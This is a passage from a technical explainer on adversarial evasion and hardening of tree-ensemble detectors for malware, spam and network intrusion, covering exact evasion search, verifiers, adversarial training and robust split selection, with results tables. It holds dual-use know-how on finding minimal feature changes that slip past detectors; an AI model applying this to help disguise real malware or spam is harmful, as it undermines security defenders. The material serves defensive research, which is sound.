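Finally, the program needs a distance to minimise. An attacker never gains by moving a feature further than the edge of the next box, so each feature has only a few distances worth considering. Lowering x₁ past 0.6 takes a change of 0.1, and continuing past 0.4 takes another 0.2. Lowering x₂ past 0.5 takes 0.1. This gives

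$$L_1 = 0.2\,p_A + 0.1\,p_B + 0.1\,p_C \qquad L_0 = p_B + p_C$$

For L∞, the solver minimises b subject to b ≥ 0.2p_A + 0.1p_B and b ≥ 0.1p_C. The same construction works for any cost that is a sum over the features, including one with separate weights for raising and lowering each feature.

### How the solver proves an answer

The solver first lets the split variables take fractional values, which makes the problem much easier. For L∞ in the example, it can set p_B and p_C to 0.75 each and reach b = 0.075. No real input can produce these fractional values, but 0.075 is a useful lower bound on the true minimum.

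The solver then tries p_B = 0 and p_B = 1 separately. If p_B is 0, then p_A must be 0 too, and p_C alone can't supply the two votes the attacker needs. If p_B is 1, b is at least 0.1, and setting p_C to 1 gives an evasion with b equal to 0.1. The solver has therefore found an evasion and proved that no cheaper one exists.

Sometimes no values satisfy all the rules. The program is then infeasible, which proves that no evasion exists within the attacker's limits. For example, if the attacker can't lower x₁ at all, p_A and p_B stay at 0. Only tree C can change its vote, so the program has no solution.

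The program can also rule out some inputs that no real file could produce. For example, a detector might record a file's type in several 0-or-1 features, exactly one of which is 1. Kantchelian and colleagues show that one extra rule enforces this.

### Symbolic prediction

The exact program can take a long time to solve, so Kantchelian and colleagues also designed an approximate attack. At each step, it makes the single-feature change that moves the score furthest towards the other label, and it stops when the label flips. This tends to keep the L0 distance small but doesn't guarantee the minimum.

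Brute force would find the best single change by running the ensemble once for every threshold it contains. A faster algorithm, symbolic prediction, sends the input down each tree while letting any one feature take any value. At each split, it follows every branch the input could reach with at most one feature changed, and it notes the range that feature must fall in. It visits each node at most once. At each leaf, it records how much the tree's output would change, then adds up these changes across all the trees.

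In the three-tree example, moving x₁ below 0.4 lowers tree A's output by 2, and moving it below 0.6 lowers tree B's by 2. A value below 0.4 does both, lowering the total score by 4. Moving x₂ below 0.5 lowers tree C's output by 2. The attack therefore moves x₁ below 0.4, which takes the score from +3 to −1, and stops after one change, the optimal result under L0. The attack can miss the optimum when two features lower the score only if both change, because neither looks useful by itself.

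Symbolic prediction was fast enough to produce more than 11 million evasive images for adversarial boosting, in which each new tree also trains on evasions of the trees before it.

### Handwritten digits in 2016

Kantchelian and colleagues tested seven models on distinguishing handwritten 2s from 6s. The images have 784 pixels, and each pixel is a feature the attacker can change independently. The researchers took 100 test images that every model classified correctly and looked for the smallest evasion under L0, L1, L2 and L∞.

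The tree ensembles were among the most accurate models, but under every distance measure they could be evaded with smaller changes than the other models. The boosted trees misclassified 0.25% of the test images and the random forest 0.20%, compared with 0.25% for a small neural network and 1.5% for two linear models. A support vector machine with a curved boundary appeared to be the hardest to evade.

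The comparison is somewhat unfair to the trees, because the solver found the exact minimum change needed to evade them, while the researchers could only run approximate attacks on the neural network and the support vector machine. A better attack might have evaded those two with smaller changes. The solver also found the exact minimum for the linear models, so their comparison with the trees doesn't have this problem, and they too were harder to evade than the trees.

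### Faster attacks and verifiers

Later researchers have mostly tried to avoid solving the full program. An attack that finds an evasion at a distance of 0.03 shows that the minimum distance is at most 0.03. A verifier might prove that no evasion exists within 0.02, which gives a lower bound. When the two bounds are close, solving for the exact minimum adds little information.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues built a verifier that treats the ensemble as a graph. Each leaf is a node, and an edge joins two leaves from different trees if some input can reach both. A clique is a set of nodes that are all joined to one another. If a clique contains one leaf from every tree, some input reaches all those leaves, because the inputs that reach each leaf form a box, and boxes that overlap in pairs always have a region in common. The verifier must therefore check whether any such clique within the attacker's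 reach has a score that gives the wrong label.

Listing all the cliques can take exponential time, so the verifier starts with a rough bound by adding up the values of the worst reachable leaf in each tree. This bound is too pessimistic if one tree votes −1 only for short files and another votes −1 only for long ones, since no file can get both votes. The verifier then merges the trees into groups of two to four and finds the worst clique in each group, which removes such contradictions within a group. It can repeat the merging until only one group is left and the answer is exact, or stop earlier with a valid bound.

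The table gives some of their results for ordinary boosted trees, with L∞ distances measured on features rescaled to between 0 and 1. The distances and times are averages per input.

| Data | Exact distance | Time | Proven lower bound | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.210 | 0.012 s | 0.208 | 0.001 s |
| Handwritten 2s and 6s | 0.057 | 23 s | 0.046 | 0.6 s |
| All ten digits | 0.011 | 367 s | 0.011 | 5.1 s |
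| Particle collisions | 0.0028 | 68 min | 0.0022 | 1.3 s |
| Web spam | 0.00076 | 47 s | 0.0005 | 0.4 s |

For web spam, changing each feature by less than 0.1% of its range was enough, on average, to evade detection. This is the most security-relevant result in the table, but the test let the attacker change every feature in either direction, and nobody checked whether the changes were possible on a real web page.

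Chen, Zhang and colleagues also tried letting the program's variables take fractional values. This took almost as long as the exact search on the larger ensembles and gave much weaker bounds. For all ten digits, it proved a distance of only 0.003.

*An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) describes a fast attack that starts with any evasion, however large, and moves it closer to the original input. The attack represents an input by its leaf tuple, the list of leaves it reaches. At each step, it considers the tuples that differ from the current one in a single tree's leaf, and moves to the one closest to the original input that still evades detection. In the three-tree example, it might start at (0.3, 0.4), where all three trees vote −1. Switching tree A back to +1 lets x₁ rise to just below 0.6, and x₂ can rise to just below 0.5. This is the smallest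 evasion under L1 and L∞, and the attack stops there because switching another tree would restore the malicious label.

On the ten digits, the leaf-tuple attack took 0.24 seconds per image and the exact program took 375 seconds, but the attack's changes were on average about twice the minimum size under L∞. An attack that used only the detector's labels found changes 14 times the minimum. On the particle data, the leaf-tuple attack took 0.04 seconds and the exact program took 52 minutes, and their average change sizes agreed to three decimal places.

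Devos, Meert and Davis (2020), in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, fix a distance in advance and search for the most extreme score that an input within that distance of the original can get. Their algorithm, Veritas, chooses one leaf from each tree. To decide which partial choice to extend, it adds the values of the leaves chosen so far to the most extreme value still possible in each remaining tree. This sum is at least as extreme as the true extreme, so if even the sum would not change the label, Veritas has proved the detector robust within that distance. Veritas can also give less weight to the remaining trees, which lets it complete a set of leaves sooner and produce an actual evasion. If stopped early, it still gives upper and lower bounds on the true extreme.

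Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024), in *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, found that evasions of one ensemble tend to change the same few features. On digits and web spam, fewer than 10% of the features were changed in more than 5% of the evasions. Their method solves a few hundred cases, counts which features change, and then fixes the others at their original values. This removes branches that the input can no longer reach, which makes the remaining searches smaller.

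Searching only these features made the exact program and Veritas 7.7 times as fast on average. The shorter search missed 6.4% of the inputs for which a full search could find an evasion. Running the full search whenever the shorter one fails recovers them but gives up some of the speed. An attacker could use the same result to decide which features to work on, and a defender could use it to find the features that make the detector fragile.

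Random forests took longer to search than boosted trees. On six of the ten datasets, the exact program had not finished processing 10,000 inputs for a random forest after six hours. But a slow search doesn't imply a robust detector. When Zhang and colleagues computed exact L2 distances for the ten digits, the average was only 0.018 for a random forest, compared with 0.043 for boosted trees.

### Network detectors that resist exact search

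Zaro (2026) used the exact program on intrusion detectors in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* and found very few evasions. The detectors classify network flows, which summarise the traffic in a connection, using 82 features such as packet sizes and timing. The tree ensembles were a random forest with 100 trees and an XGBoost model with 300. Zaro set each threshold to flag about 1% of benign flows.

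The attacker could change the 42 features that depend at least partly on what the attacker's own computer sends and when. The server's responses and the protocol flags stayed fixed. Each of the 42 features could move up or down by up to a set budget, measured in standard deviations on a logarithmic scale. A budget of 0.2 lets the attacker roughly double a typical feature, and a budget of 0.5 lets the attacker multiply it by about five. The program also kept counts as whole numbers and each average between its minimum and maximum.

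| Budget | Random forest, flows still detected | XGBoost, flows still detected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99.8% to 99.9% | 100.0% |
| 0.5 | 98.8% to 99.3% | 99.3% to 99.7% |

The lower number in each range counts only flows for which the program was infeasible, meaning that no evasion exists within the limits, and the upper number adds flows that the solver left undecided. At the larger budget, XGBoost therefore provably detects more than 99% of the tested flows, and the random forest provably detects 98.8%. Across all runs, the solver found 55 working evasions and left 49 flows undecided, some because it ran out of time and others because its solution did not evade the actual detector.

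The neural networks did much worse. At a budget of 0.5, an attack that used only their scores cut detection to 18.7% for a convolutional network and 66.7% for a transformer. This reverses the 2016 result, in which the trees were easier to evade than the neural network.

### What could explain the difference

Zaro suggests that many of the trees' splits use features that the attacker could not change, but did not test this. In the three-tree example, changing each feature by 0.1 is enough for evasion when both are free, but no evasion exists when x₁ is fixed. The digit test let the attacker change every pixel, whereas 40 of the 82 network-flow features were fixed. Repeating the exact search on the network flows with all 82 features free would show how much of the robustness comes from fixing those 40.

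The threshold may matter as well. Kantchelian and colleagues used the usual threshold of zero, so an attacker only had to push the trees' combined output just past zero. If a detector separates known attacks from benign traffic almost perfectly, the threshold that flags 1% of benign flows can be very low, and the attacker then has to change the outputs of many more trees. If the three-tree detector flagged any input with at least one malicious vote, the smallest L∞ evasion would rise from 0.1 to 0.3. Zaro doesn't report the thresholds of the two ensembles, so this explanation is also untested.

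The data probably contribute to the result, since even among ordinary boosted trees the average exact distance ranged from 0.00076 for web spam to 0.210 for breast cancer. High accuracy alone can't explain it, because the tree ensembles in the digit test were also more than 99.7% accurate. A weak attack can't explain it either, because both studies used an exact search. The budgets in the two tests are on different scales, so a budget of 0.5 for network flows can't be compared directly with a distance of 0.057 for digits.

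The proof also depends on the box being loose enough to include everything a real attacker can do. Pierazzi and colleagues showed that ruling out every evasion in the feature space rules out real ones only under this condition. The box holds the size of a server's response fixed, for example, but an attacker can change it by requesting a larger page.

An attacker can also switch to a kind of attack that the detector has never seen. Zaro retrained each detector without one of six families of attack and tested it on that family. On average, the random forest caught 76.2% of the unseen attacks and XGBoost caught 40.2%, at the same threshold of 1% false alarms. XGBoost caught 4% of password-guessing attacks when it had not trained on any. On a second dataset, the averages were 83.3% for the random forest and 71.0% for XGBoost, still well below their detection rates for disguised versions of attacks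 they had trained on.

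## Training detectors on evasive examples

A search for evasions also gives the defender new training data. In adversarial training, the defender trains a detector, attacks it, adds the evasive inputs to the training data with the label "malicious", and retrains the detector. The defender repeats this for a set number of rounds or until the attack produces no new evasions.

One round of retraining is often not enough, as the tree for the ten invented PDFs shows. Its root split tests whether a file has fewer than four pages, so an attacker can evade it by lengthening every malicious file to four pages. The defender adds these five longer files to the training data as malicious and retrains. The new root split is "fewer than 5 pages", because it now has the largest gain (0.32, compared with 0.15 for the JavaScript split). The attacker then evades the new tree by adding one more page to each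 file.

The aim of the loop can be written as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} \; \max_{\tilde{x} \in D_k(x)} L(y, f_\theta(\tilde{x}))$$

Here θ is everything that training can adjust, such as a tree's splits and leaf values. D_k(x) is the set of changed inputs within distance k of x, and the loss L is the penalty for a wrong prediction. The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the permitted change that gives the highest loss. The defender solves the outer minimum by finding the detector with the smallest total loss under those changes. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* explains that adversarial training only estimates the inner maximum, by running an attack. If the attack misses the worst change, the detector never trains on it, so the method doesn't guarantee robustness.

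In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022), Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues distinguish between generating new evasive examples throughout training and generating them once before retraining. For a neural network, the first approach takes 8 to 10 times as much computing as ordinary training. A random forest doesn't learn in small steps, so defenders usually retrain it from scratch. Boosting adds one tree at a time, so defenders can generate new evasive examples between trees.

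### Adversarial boosting

Kantchelian and colleagues tested adversarial boosting on handwritten 2s and 6s. In each round, they used symbolic prediction to search for the most damaging change of up to 28 pixels to each of the 11,876 training images. They chose 28 pixels, the length of the image's diagonal, because changing so few cannot turn a 2 into a 6. They then trained the next tree on both the original images and the changed copies. Training took 1,000 rounds, but no round used more than 24,000 images.

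The hardened model misclassified 0.20% of the 1,990 test images, compared with 0.25% for ordinary boosted trees, a difference of one image. Hardening therefore did not reduce accuracy, although it required deeper trees (six levels instead of four). Evading the hardened model took changes to more pixels than evading the support vector machine, previously the hardest model to evade. But evading the hardened model took smaller changes than evading ordinary boosted trees when the changes were measured by L1, L2 or L∞ distance.

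The loss of robustness under the other distances is more certain than the gain under L0. The exact solver had not finished on the hardened model after a day, so Kantchelian and colleagues reported the best evasion it found within an hour. If smaller evasions exist, the gain under L0 is smaller than reported, and the model is even weaker under the other distances.

Training can make a detector harder to evade under one distance but easier under others. Suppose every feature of a malicious input is 1.0. One detector flags the input if its first feature is at least 0.5. Another takes a majority vote among five features, each with a threshold of 0.9. An attacker can evade the first by lowering one feature by just over 0.5, and the second by lowering three features by just over 0.1 each. The second detector is therefore harder to evade under L0 (3 against 1) but easier under L1 (0.3 against 0.5)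 and L∞ (0.1 against 0.5). Training only against changes to a few features favours detectors like the second.

A defender has to decide which changes real attackers can easily make before choosing an attack to train against. Kantchelian and colleagues did not test adversarial boosting on malware, and they say it is unknown whether the method would work on every dataset.

### The price in false alarms

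Adversarial training can also make a detector flag more benign files. In the second round of the ten-file example, the attacker lengthens M5, the malicious file without JavaScript, to five pages. M5 then has the same two feature values as B2, a benign five-page file without JavaScript. A detector that uses only these features cannot tell the two files apart, so if it catches M5, it will also flag B2.

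*On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* reports that two early attempts at adversarial training led to far more false alarms. The false positive rate rose to as high as 85% for a PDF detector in follow-up work by Xu and colleagues, and to 67% for an Android detector built by Grosse and colleagues, rates too high for practical use.

Later results on PDFs from the same archive were much better. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) retrained several PDF detectors in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, and the ROC AUC stayed at about 99% or higher. The comparison is loose because ROC AUC doesn't measure the false positive rate at any particular threshold. Some of the retrained detectors caught noticeably less malware at false positive rates below about 1%, the range security products have to operate in.

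### Feature-space examples and real PDFs

Most researchers who study adversarial training alter feature values, because building and testing real evasive files is slow. Tong and colleagues tested whether a detector trained on these altered values can withstand attacks that use real PDFs.

All four detectors were support vector machines, so the results may not carry over to tree ensembles. Two were the original Hidost and a later version that merges similar paths, leaving 961. The other two used PDFrate's documented features, one with their actual values and the other with only whether each value was zero.

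The feature-space attack started from the features x_M of a malicious file and looked for a changed list x that minimised

$$f(x) + \lambda \sum_i (x_i - x_{M,i})^2$$

The first term is the detector's score, and the second is a penalty for changing features. With yes-or-no features, the sum in the penalty is the number of features changed. If λ is 0.005, a change is worthwhile only if it lowers the score by more than 0.005. The attack adjusted one randomly chosen feature at a time and repeated the search from several starting points.

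For comparison, Tong and colleagues trained the detectors on real PDFs that Xu and colleagues' genetic attack made from 40 malicious files. Against the original Hidost, the attack did not fail often until after six rounds of retraining, and after ten it found no new evasions. They then ran the attack again on each finished detector, using 100 other malicious files. The table gives the percentage of these files that the attack could not disguise.

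| Detector | No adversarial training | Feature-space examples | Feature-space, conserved features fixed | Real PDFs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidost, original | 16% | 62% | 87% | 96% |
| Hidost, later version | 2% | 70% | 100% | 98% |
| PDFrate, actual values | 2% | 100% | Not applicable | 96% |
| PDFrate, yes or no | 100% | 100% | 100% | Not needed |

The 16% for the original Hidost corrects an earlier result. Xu and colleagues had reported that their attack succeeded on every file, but Tong and colleagues found a bug that made the attack test the wrong feature values.

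Feature-space training was enough to protect PDFrate against real attacks, but it left both versions of Hidost open to many of them. The yes-or-no version of PDFrate withstood the genetic attack without any special training, which surprised the researchers. It may have held up partly because, like Hidost, it ignores counts.

### Conserved features

Tong and colleagues traced Hidost's remaining weakness to feature-space examples that no working malware could match. An unrestricted attack can switch off the feature for the path to a malicious script, but a real PDF without that path would not run the script. They call a feature conserved if an attacker cannot change it by itself without breaking the malicious function. An automated procedure found eight such features in the original Hidost, seven in the later version and four in the yes-or-no version of PDFrate.

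They then repeated the feature-space training but required the attack to leave the conserved features unchanged. This raised the original Hidost from 62% to 87% and the later version from 70% to 100%. It also recovered much of the detection lost at low false positive rates. Keeping only the JavaScript features unchanged, the obvious choice for an expert, worked even better for the original Hidost (100%) but much worse for the later version (53%).

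Ordinary feature selection doesn't find the conserved features. When the researchers forced a linear model to keep only eight of Hidost's features, just three of them were conserved, and the model was easy to evade. Some features separate malicious files from benign ones only because malware authors are careless. For instance, they may leave out the author's name, which is easy to fix.

However, a detector needs more than conserved features. One that used only the original Hidost's eight conserved features withstood every genetic attack, but it missed 11% of ordinary malware at a false positive rate of 4%. A simple check for JavaScript missed 14% at the same false positive rate.

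### Attacks the detector has not trained on

Training detectors on real PDFs produced by an attack gave good protection against that attack but often failed against others. MalGAN, which adds features chosen by a neural network, evaded most of these detectors every time but never evaded those trained with conserved features. Reverse mimicry also defeated most of the detectors trained on real PDFs.

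Tong and colleagues wrote another attack to exploit a flaw in how their copy of PDFrate reads object names. The attack always evaded a detector that uses only conserved features. The version of PDFrate that uses actual feature values caught 30% of the disguised files after training on real PDFs, and all of them after feature-space training.

The MalGAN result is weaker evidence than the others because the attack worked only in the feature space. MalGAN also resembles the feature-space attack that the more successful detectors had trained against.

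The genetic attack may have produced examples that were too alike. It took all its benign material from the same three PDFs in both training and testing, so a detector could have learned to recognise that material. If so, the 96% and 98% in the table would also be too optimistic. Repeating the test with other benign PDFs would show whether it did.

### Botnets, text and Windows programs

Dyrmishi and colleagues compared realistic and unrealistic examples in three other fields. For botnet traffic, the unrealistic attack changed features freely, while the realistic one kept them consistent, so that more packets also meant more bytes. For text, the unrealistic attack inserted typos and the realistic one substituted synonyms. For Windows malware, the realistic attack was AIMED, a genetic attack that modifies actual programs and checks in a sandbox that they still work.

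The table gives the percentage of realistic attacks that each model still classified correctly. The botnet and text rows each show one of three datasets.

| Task | No adversarial training | Unrealistic examples | Realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet traffic | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Windows malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

The malware result is the most relevant to tree ensembles because the detector was a random forest. Training on 1,500 realistic examples cut the share of modified programs it missed from about 24% to 5% and slightly raised its accuracy on ordinary files. Each realistic example took about 45 seconds to make, compared with 0.002 seconds for an unrealistic one, but increasing the number of unrealistic examples to 6,000 made no difference.

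Dyrmishi and colleagues also tried a feature-space attack that preserved some known relations between features in real programs, such as that between the total number of imports and the individual imports listed. Training on its examples did not help either. The forest then caught 75.8% of the modified programs, slightly fewer than before.

They attribute the differences between fields to how closely the two kinds of example resemble each other. In botnet traffic, both attacks moved the features in nearly the same direction and mostly changed the same feature, the number of bytes sent from a port that botnets commonly use. In Windows malware, AIMED moved the features much further than the rule-abiding attack did, and in a different direction. AIMED altered hundreds of features related to imports, whereas the rule-abiding attack altered only features that count byte values.

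I think the forest result may understate how well feature-space training can work. Tong and colleagues kept attacking the retrained detector, but Dyrmishi and colleagues retrained the forest only once. Their unrestricted attack also used the gradient of a substitute neural network, so its examples were not aimed at the forest. The result is still evidence against the form of adversarial training that takes the least computation, which is to generate one batch of altered features and retrain.

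### A large set of evasive Windows programs

Making realistic examples is less of an obstacle if defenders can share them. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) released 77,943 Windows malware programs modified with five attack tools. The dataset groups 44,347 of them by malware family and the other 33,596 by type, such as spyware. Among the original programs that a detector trained on EMBER's 2018 data caught, 98.4% in the family group and 92.2% in the type group evaded it after modification.

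New LightGBM detectors were trained on data in which modified programs made up between 0.1% and 20%. Detectors trained without modified programs missed 26.1% of the modified test programs in the family part and 72.9% in the type part. Adding correctly labelled modified programs to the training data reduced both figures, apart from minor fluctuations in the family part.

Wrong labels had the opposite effect. When modified programs labelled "benign" made up 0.5% of the training data, the family detector missed 92.8% of the modified test programs. A defender who tested only on ordinary files would not have noticed the problem, because the detector's F1 score on them stayed at 0.996. The F1 score combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

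This matters for defenders who collect evasive files during operation and let another detector label them. Any file that evades both detectors enters the training data as benign, so the adversarial training poisons the detector. Defenders who modify known malware themselves avoid this problem because they already know the correct label.

The improvement with correct labels may not hold against a determined attacker. Košťál and Jureček tested the retrained detectors on programs the same tools had already made, and did not run the tools again against the new detectors. They also did not check that the modified programs still worked, and they discovered only after the training experiments that one tool had returned many duplicates.

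Some of the evasion may also be due to the 2018 detector's age. It caught only 42.1% of the unmodified programs in the family part, while the newer EMBER2024 detector caught 97.6%. The researchers had difficulty evading EMBER2024 with every tool they tried against it.

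## Building trees from splits that withstand manipulation

Adversarial training adds evasive inputs to the training data but keeps the usual rule for choosing splits. Robust splitting instead judges each possible split by how well it would separate the training files after an attacker had changed their features. This avoids running an attack between rounds of training, which matters because the exact search can take up to an hour to find one evasion of a large ensemble.

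Chen, Wang and colleagues illustrate the idea of cost-aware trees with six training files and one feature that is easier to lower than to raise. The feature values below are invented to fit their example.

| File | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature value | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Class | M | M | M | M | B | B |

Suppose an attacker can raise a file's feature value by up to 0.05 or lower it by up to 0.15, whether the file is malicious or benign. Ordinary training puts the threshold at 0.55, halfway between files 4 and 5, and classifies all six files correctly. But the attacker can raise file 4 to 0.57 and lower file 5 to 0.43, so that both are misclassified and accuracy falls to 66.7%.

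A threshold of 0.31, halfway between files 3 and 4, misclassifies file 4 even without an attack, which gives an accuracy of 83.3%. The attacker can't move any file across this threshold, because file 3 can rise only to 0.15 and file 4 can fall only to 0.37. Accuracy therefore stays at 83.3% under attack.

### The worst-case gain

Ordinary training selects the first threshold, 0.55, because its gain is higher. The six files have a Gini impurity of 0.444 before any split. Splitting at 0.55 removes all of it, for a gain of 0.444, while splitting at 0.31 gives a gain of only 0.222.

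Robust training compares splits by the gain that remains after the most damaging attack. It first finds the uncertain set, the files that the attacker can move across the threshold. If the attacker can raise a feature by up to h and lower it by up to l, the uncertain set for a threshold η contains the files with values between η − h and η + l. For the threshold at 0.55, this range is 0.50 to 0.70 and contains files 4 and 5. For the threshold at 0.31, the range contains no files.

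Let s be the impurity or loss that training tries to reduce, I all the files at the node, and L and R the files that are certain to go left and right. The attacker divides the uncertain set into a part U_L that goes left and a part U_R that goes right. The worst-case gain is then

$$\text{Gain}_{\text{worst}} = s(I) - \max_{U_L,\,U_R} s(L \cup U_L,\; R \cup U_R)$$

With two uncertain files, the attacker has four options.

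| File 4 goes | File 5 goes | Impurity after the split | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Right | 0 | 0.444 |
| Right | Right | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| Left | Left | 0.267 | 0.178 |
| Right | Left | 0.417 | 0.028 |

The worst-case gain at 0.55 is therefore 0.028. At 0.31 it is still 0.222, so robust training chooses that threshold.

Each uncertain file can go left or right independently of the others, so each one doubles the number of options. Four uncertain files give 16 options, and 20 give more than a million. The algorithm would have to repeat the search for every threshold of every feature at every node, so researchers have looked for shortcuts.

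### Checking four cases

*Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) proposed checking only four cases for each split in boosted trees: the files an attacker could move across the split all stay where they are, all go right, all go left, or all switch sides. The method uses the lowest of the four gains to estimate the worst case.

An invented example with nine files shows how this can fail. Two malicious files are certain to go left and three benign files are certain to go right. The other four are uncertain. Two malicious files and one benign file lie just left of the threshold, and one benign file lies just right of it.

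| Case | Files on the left | Files on the right | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No file moves | 4 M, 1 B | 4 B | 0.316 |
| All go left | 4 M, 2 B | 3 B | 0.198 |
| All go right | 2 M | 2 M, 5 B | 0.176 |
| All change sides | 2 M, 1 B | 2 M, 4 B | 0.049 |
| Actual worst case | 2 M, 2 B | 2 M, 3 B | 0.005 |

In the actual worst case, the attacker sends both uncertain malicious files right and both uncertain benign files left. This isn't one of the four cases, so the method estimates a gain ten times too high and might choose a split that is almost worthless under attack.

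Robust splitting raised the average exact L∞ evasion distance on the handwritten 2s and 6s from 0.064 to 0.315, while accuracy fell only from 99.8% to 99.7%. Adversarial boosting had made the same kind of model easier to evade under L∞. Chen, Zhang and colleagues suggest this happened because the first few trees, grown before the model had seen many evasions, remained in the ensemble as weak points. Robust splitting protects every tree, including the first few.

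In tests on 11 datasets, all the robust boosted-tree models were harder to evade than ordinary ones. Some were much less accurate, with accuracy in recognising a type of RNA, for example, falling from 96.5% to 88.0%. On some datasets, the robust models also needed deeper trees to stay close to the ordinary model's accuracy.

The gain on web spam is uncertain. The average distance doubled from 0.024 to 0.049, and accuracy fell only from 99.2% to 98.3%. But the exact search did not finish in the time allowed, so these distances come from an approximate attack. In the same team's later work on verification, an exact search found an average distance of only 0.00076 for ordinary boosted trees on web spam. If the ordinary models in the two studies were similar, the approximate attack made changes about 30 times larger than necessary, and the true improvement could be quite different.

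### Assigning files one at a time

Chen, Wang and colleagues replaced the four cases with a greedy search. The search starts with the files that are certain to go left or right. It then tries each uncertain file on both sides, one file at a time, and leaves it on the side that makes the split worse.

In the nine-file example, the search starts with two malicious files on the left and three benign files on the right. Placing the first uncertain malicious file on the left would keep both sides pure, so the search puts it on the right, where the impurity rises to 0.25. It puts the second there too, then puts the two uncertain benign files on the left, which brings the impurity to 0.489 and the gain to 0.005. The search finds this worst case in eight trials instead of 16. With 20 uncertain files, it would need 40 trials instead of about a million.

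The greedy search can miss the worst case because it never reconsiders a file it has already placed. In tests on four datasets, it found a more damaging assignment than the four-case method for 88% to 99.7% of splits, and a less damaging one for at most 8.6%.

The same search works for random forests and boosted trees. It can also apply the box constraint during training by allowing a different range of change for each feature and direction. If spammers can easily lower a feature, they could move many examples from above a threshold on that feature to below it, so the split has a low worst-case gain. The tree then tends to use features that are harder to change.

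### Counting files instead of searching

For a single tree that uses Gini impurity, a formula can replace the search. Uncertain files of the same class all affect the impurity in the same way, so it depends only on how many of each class go left. The nine-file example therefore has only nine outcomes, because zero, one or two of the uncertain malicious files can go left, and likewise for the benign ones.

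Vos and Verwer (2020), in *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, present an algorithm called GROOT that calculates the worst outcome directly. A split is useless when the same share of malicious and benign files goes left, since the two sides then have the same mixture as before. GROOT therefore looks for numbers x and y that satisfy

$$\frac{L_1 + x}{N_1} = \frac{L_0 + y}{N_0}$$

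Here N₁ and N₀ are the numbers of malicious and benign files at the node, L₁ and L₀ are the numbers certain to go left, and x and y are the numbers of uncertain files that the attacker sends left. GROOT takes the solution that requires moving the fewest files and rounds it to whole numbers that the attacker can achieve.

In the nine-file example, two of the four malicious files and none of the five benign files are certain to go left. If x uncertain malicious files and y uncertain benign files go left, the equation is (2 + x)/4 = y/5. No permitted values solve it exactly, but x = 0 and y = 2 come closest, with 50% of the malicious files and 40% of the benign ones on the left. The greedy search found the same worst case. The calculation takes the same time for four uncertain files as for 4,000.

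The formula doesn't carry over directly to boosted trees, where each file has its own slope g and rate of change h. Two malicious files can therefore affect the gain differently, so the algorithm can't just count them.

GROOT also has a setting that lets only malicious files move, since people rarely want their harmless email flagged as spam. In the nine-file example, this raises the worst-case gain from 0.005 to 0.049. A method that lets both classes move may therefore reject a split that would be good enough against real attackers. Another setting, ρ, is the share of files that can move, which a defender can lower if they expect only some attackers to attempt evasion. Vos and Verwer tested only ρ = 1, so their results don't show how much accuracy a lower value would recover.

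The comparison used single trees with up to four levels on 14 small datasets. The attacker could change every feature by up to 0.1 in either direction. On average, GROOT and Treant (the method with attack rules described earlier) were about 21 percentage points more accurate under attack than ordinary trees. The four-case method was about two points behind them. On one set of 4,601 emails, accuracy under attack was 34.0% for the ordinary tree, 83.7% for Treant, 84.3% for the four-case method and 87.4% for GROOT.

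GROOT trained about 100 times as fast as Treant. A later paper by the same two researchers, *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2021), still treated GROOT and Treant as the best of the methods that choose one split at a time. The simpler methods have stayed competitive because they are fast. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) compared several methods for training robust ensembles and found that random forests built with GROOT or with the 2019 method were clearly the most accurate for their training time, with and without attacks.

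### When later splits help the attacker

A split that looks robust when the algorithm chooses it can become weaker as the tree grows, because the attacker sees the finished tree and can pick whichever leaf does the most harm. Treant guards against this, unlike the four-case and greedy methods.

Calzavara and colleagues illustrate the problem using seven training items whose correct outputs are −2, −1, 0, 2, 2, 2 and 2. The loss is the sum of the squared errors. The attacker can change feature p of any item by up to 1 but can't change feature q.

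An ordinary tree with one split on p sends the first three items to a left leaf with output −1 and the other four to a right leaf with output 2. The loss is 2. But the third item is close enough to the threshold for the attacker to move it into the right leaf, which raises its squared error from 1 to 4 and the total loss to 5.

Treant takes this into account when it sets the outputs of the leaves. Let D_L and D_R be the items certain to go left and right, U the uncertain items, and ℓ the loss for one item. For each possible split, Treant chooses the outputs a and b of the two leaves to minimise

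$$\sum_{D_L} \ell(a, y) + \sum_{D_R} \ell(b, y) + \sum_{U} \max\{\ell(a, y),\, \ell(b, y)\}$$

The last term counts the larger of the two possible losses for each uncertain item, so Treant does not need to list the attacker's options. For the usual loss functions, a standard solver can find the minimum. In the example, the best outputs are −1.5 and 1.6, which reduce the loss under attack from 5 to 3.7.

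The next split makes the tree worse under attack. Treant assumes that the attacker has moved the third item to the right leaf, which now contains items with outputs 0, 2, 2, 2 and 2. A split on q can separate the 0 and one of the 2s from the other three, with new outputs of 1 and 2. But if the attacker leaves the third item alone, it goes to the left leaf, where its squared error is 2.25 instead of 1, and the loss under attack rises to 3.75.

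Treant prevents this by requiring attack invariance, which means a new split must not give the attacker a reason to change strategy. It adds a constraint that the third item's loss on the right must stay at least 2.25. This raises the new leaf's output from 1 to 1.5 and lowers the loss under attack to 3. Treant carries such constraints down the tree as the tree grows.

### How Treant did in tests

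Calzavara and colleagues tested random forests of Treant trees on three datasets, none of them about security. They wrote attack rules for each dataset, with costs in arbitrary units.

| Data | Size | Examples of attack rules |
|---|---|---|
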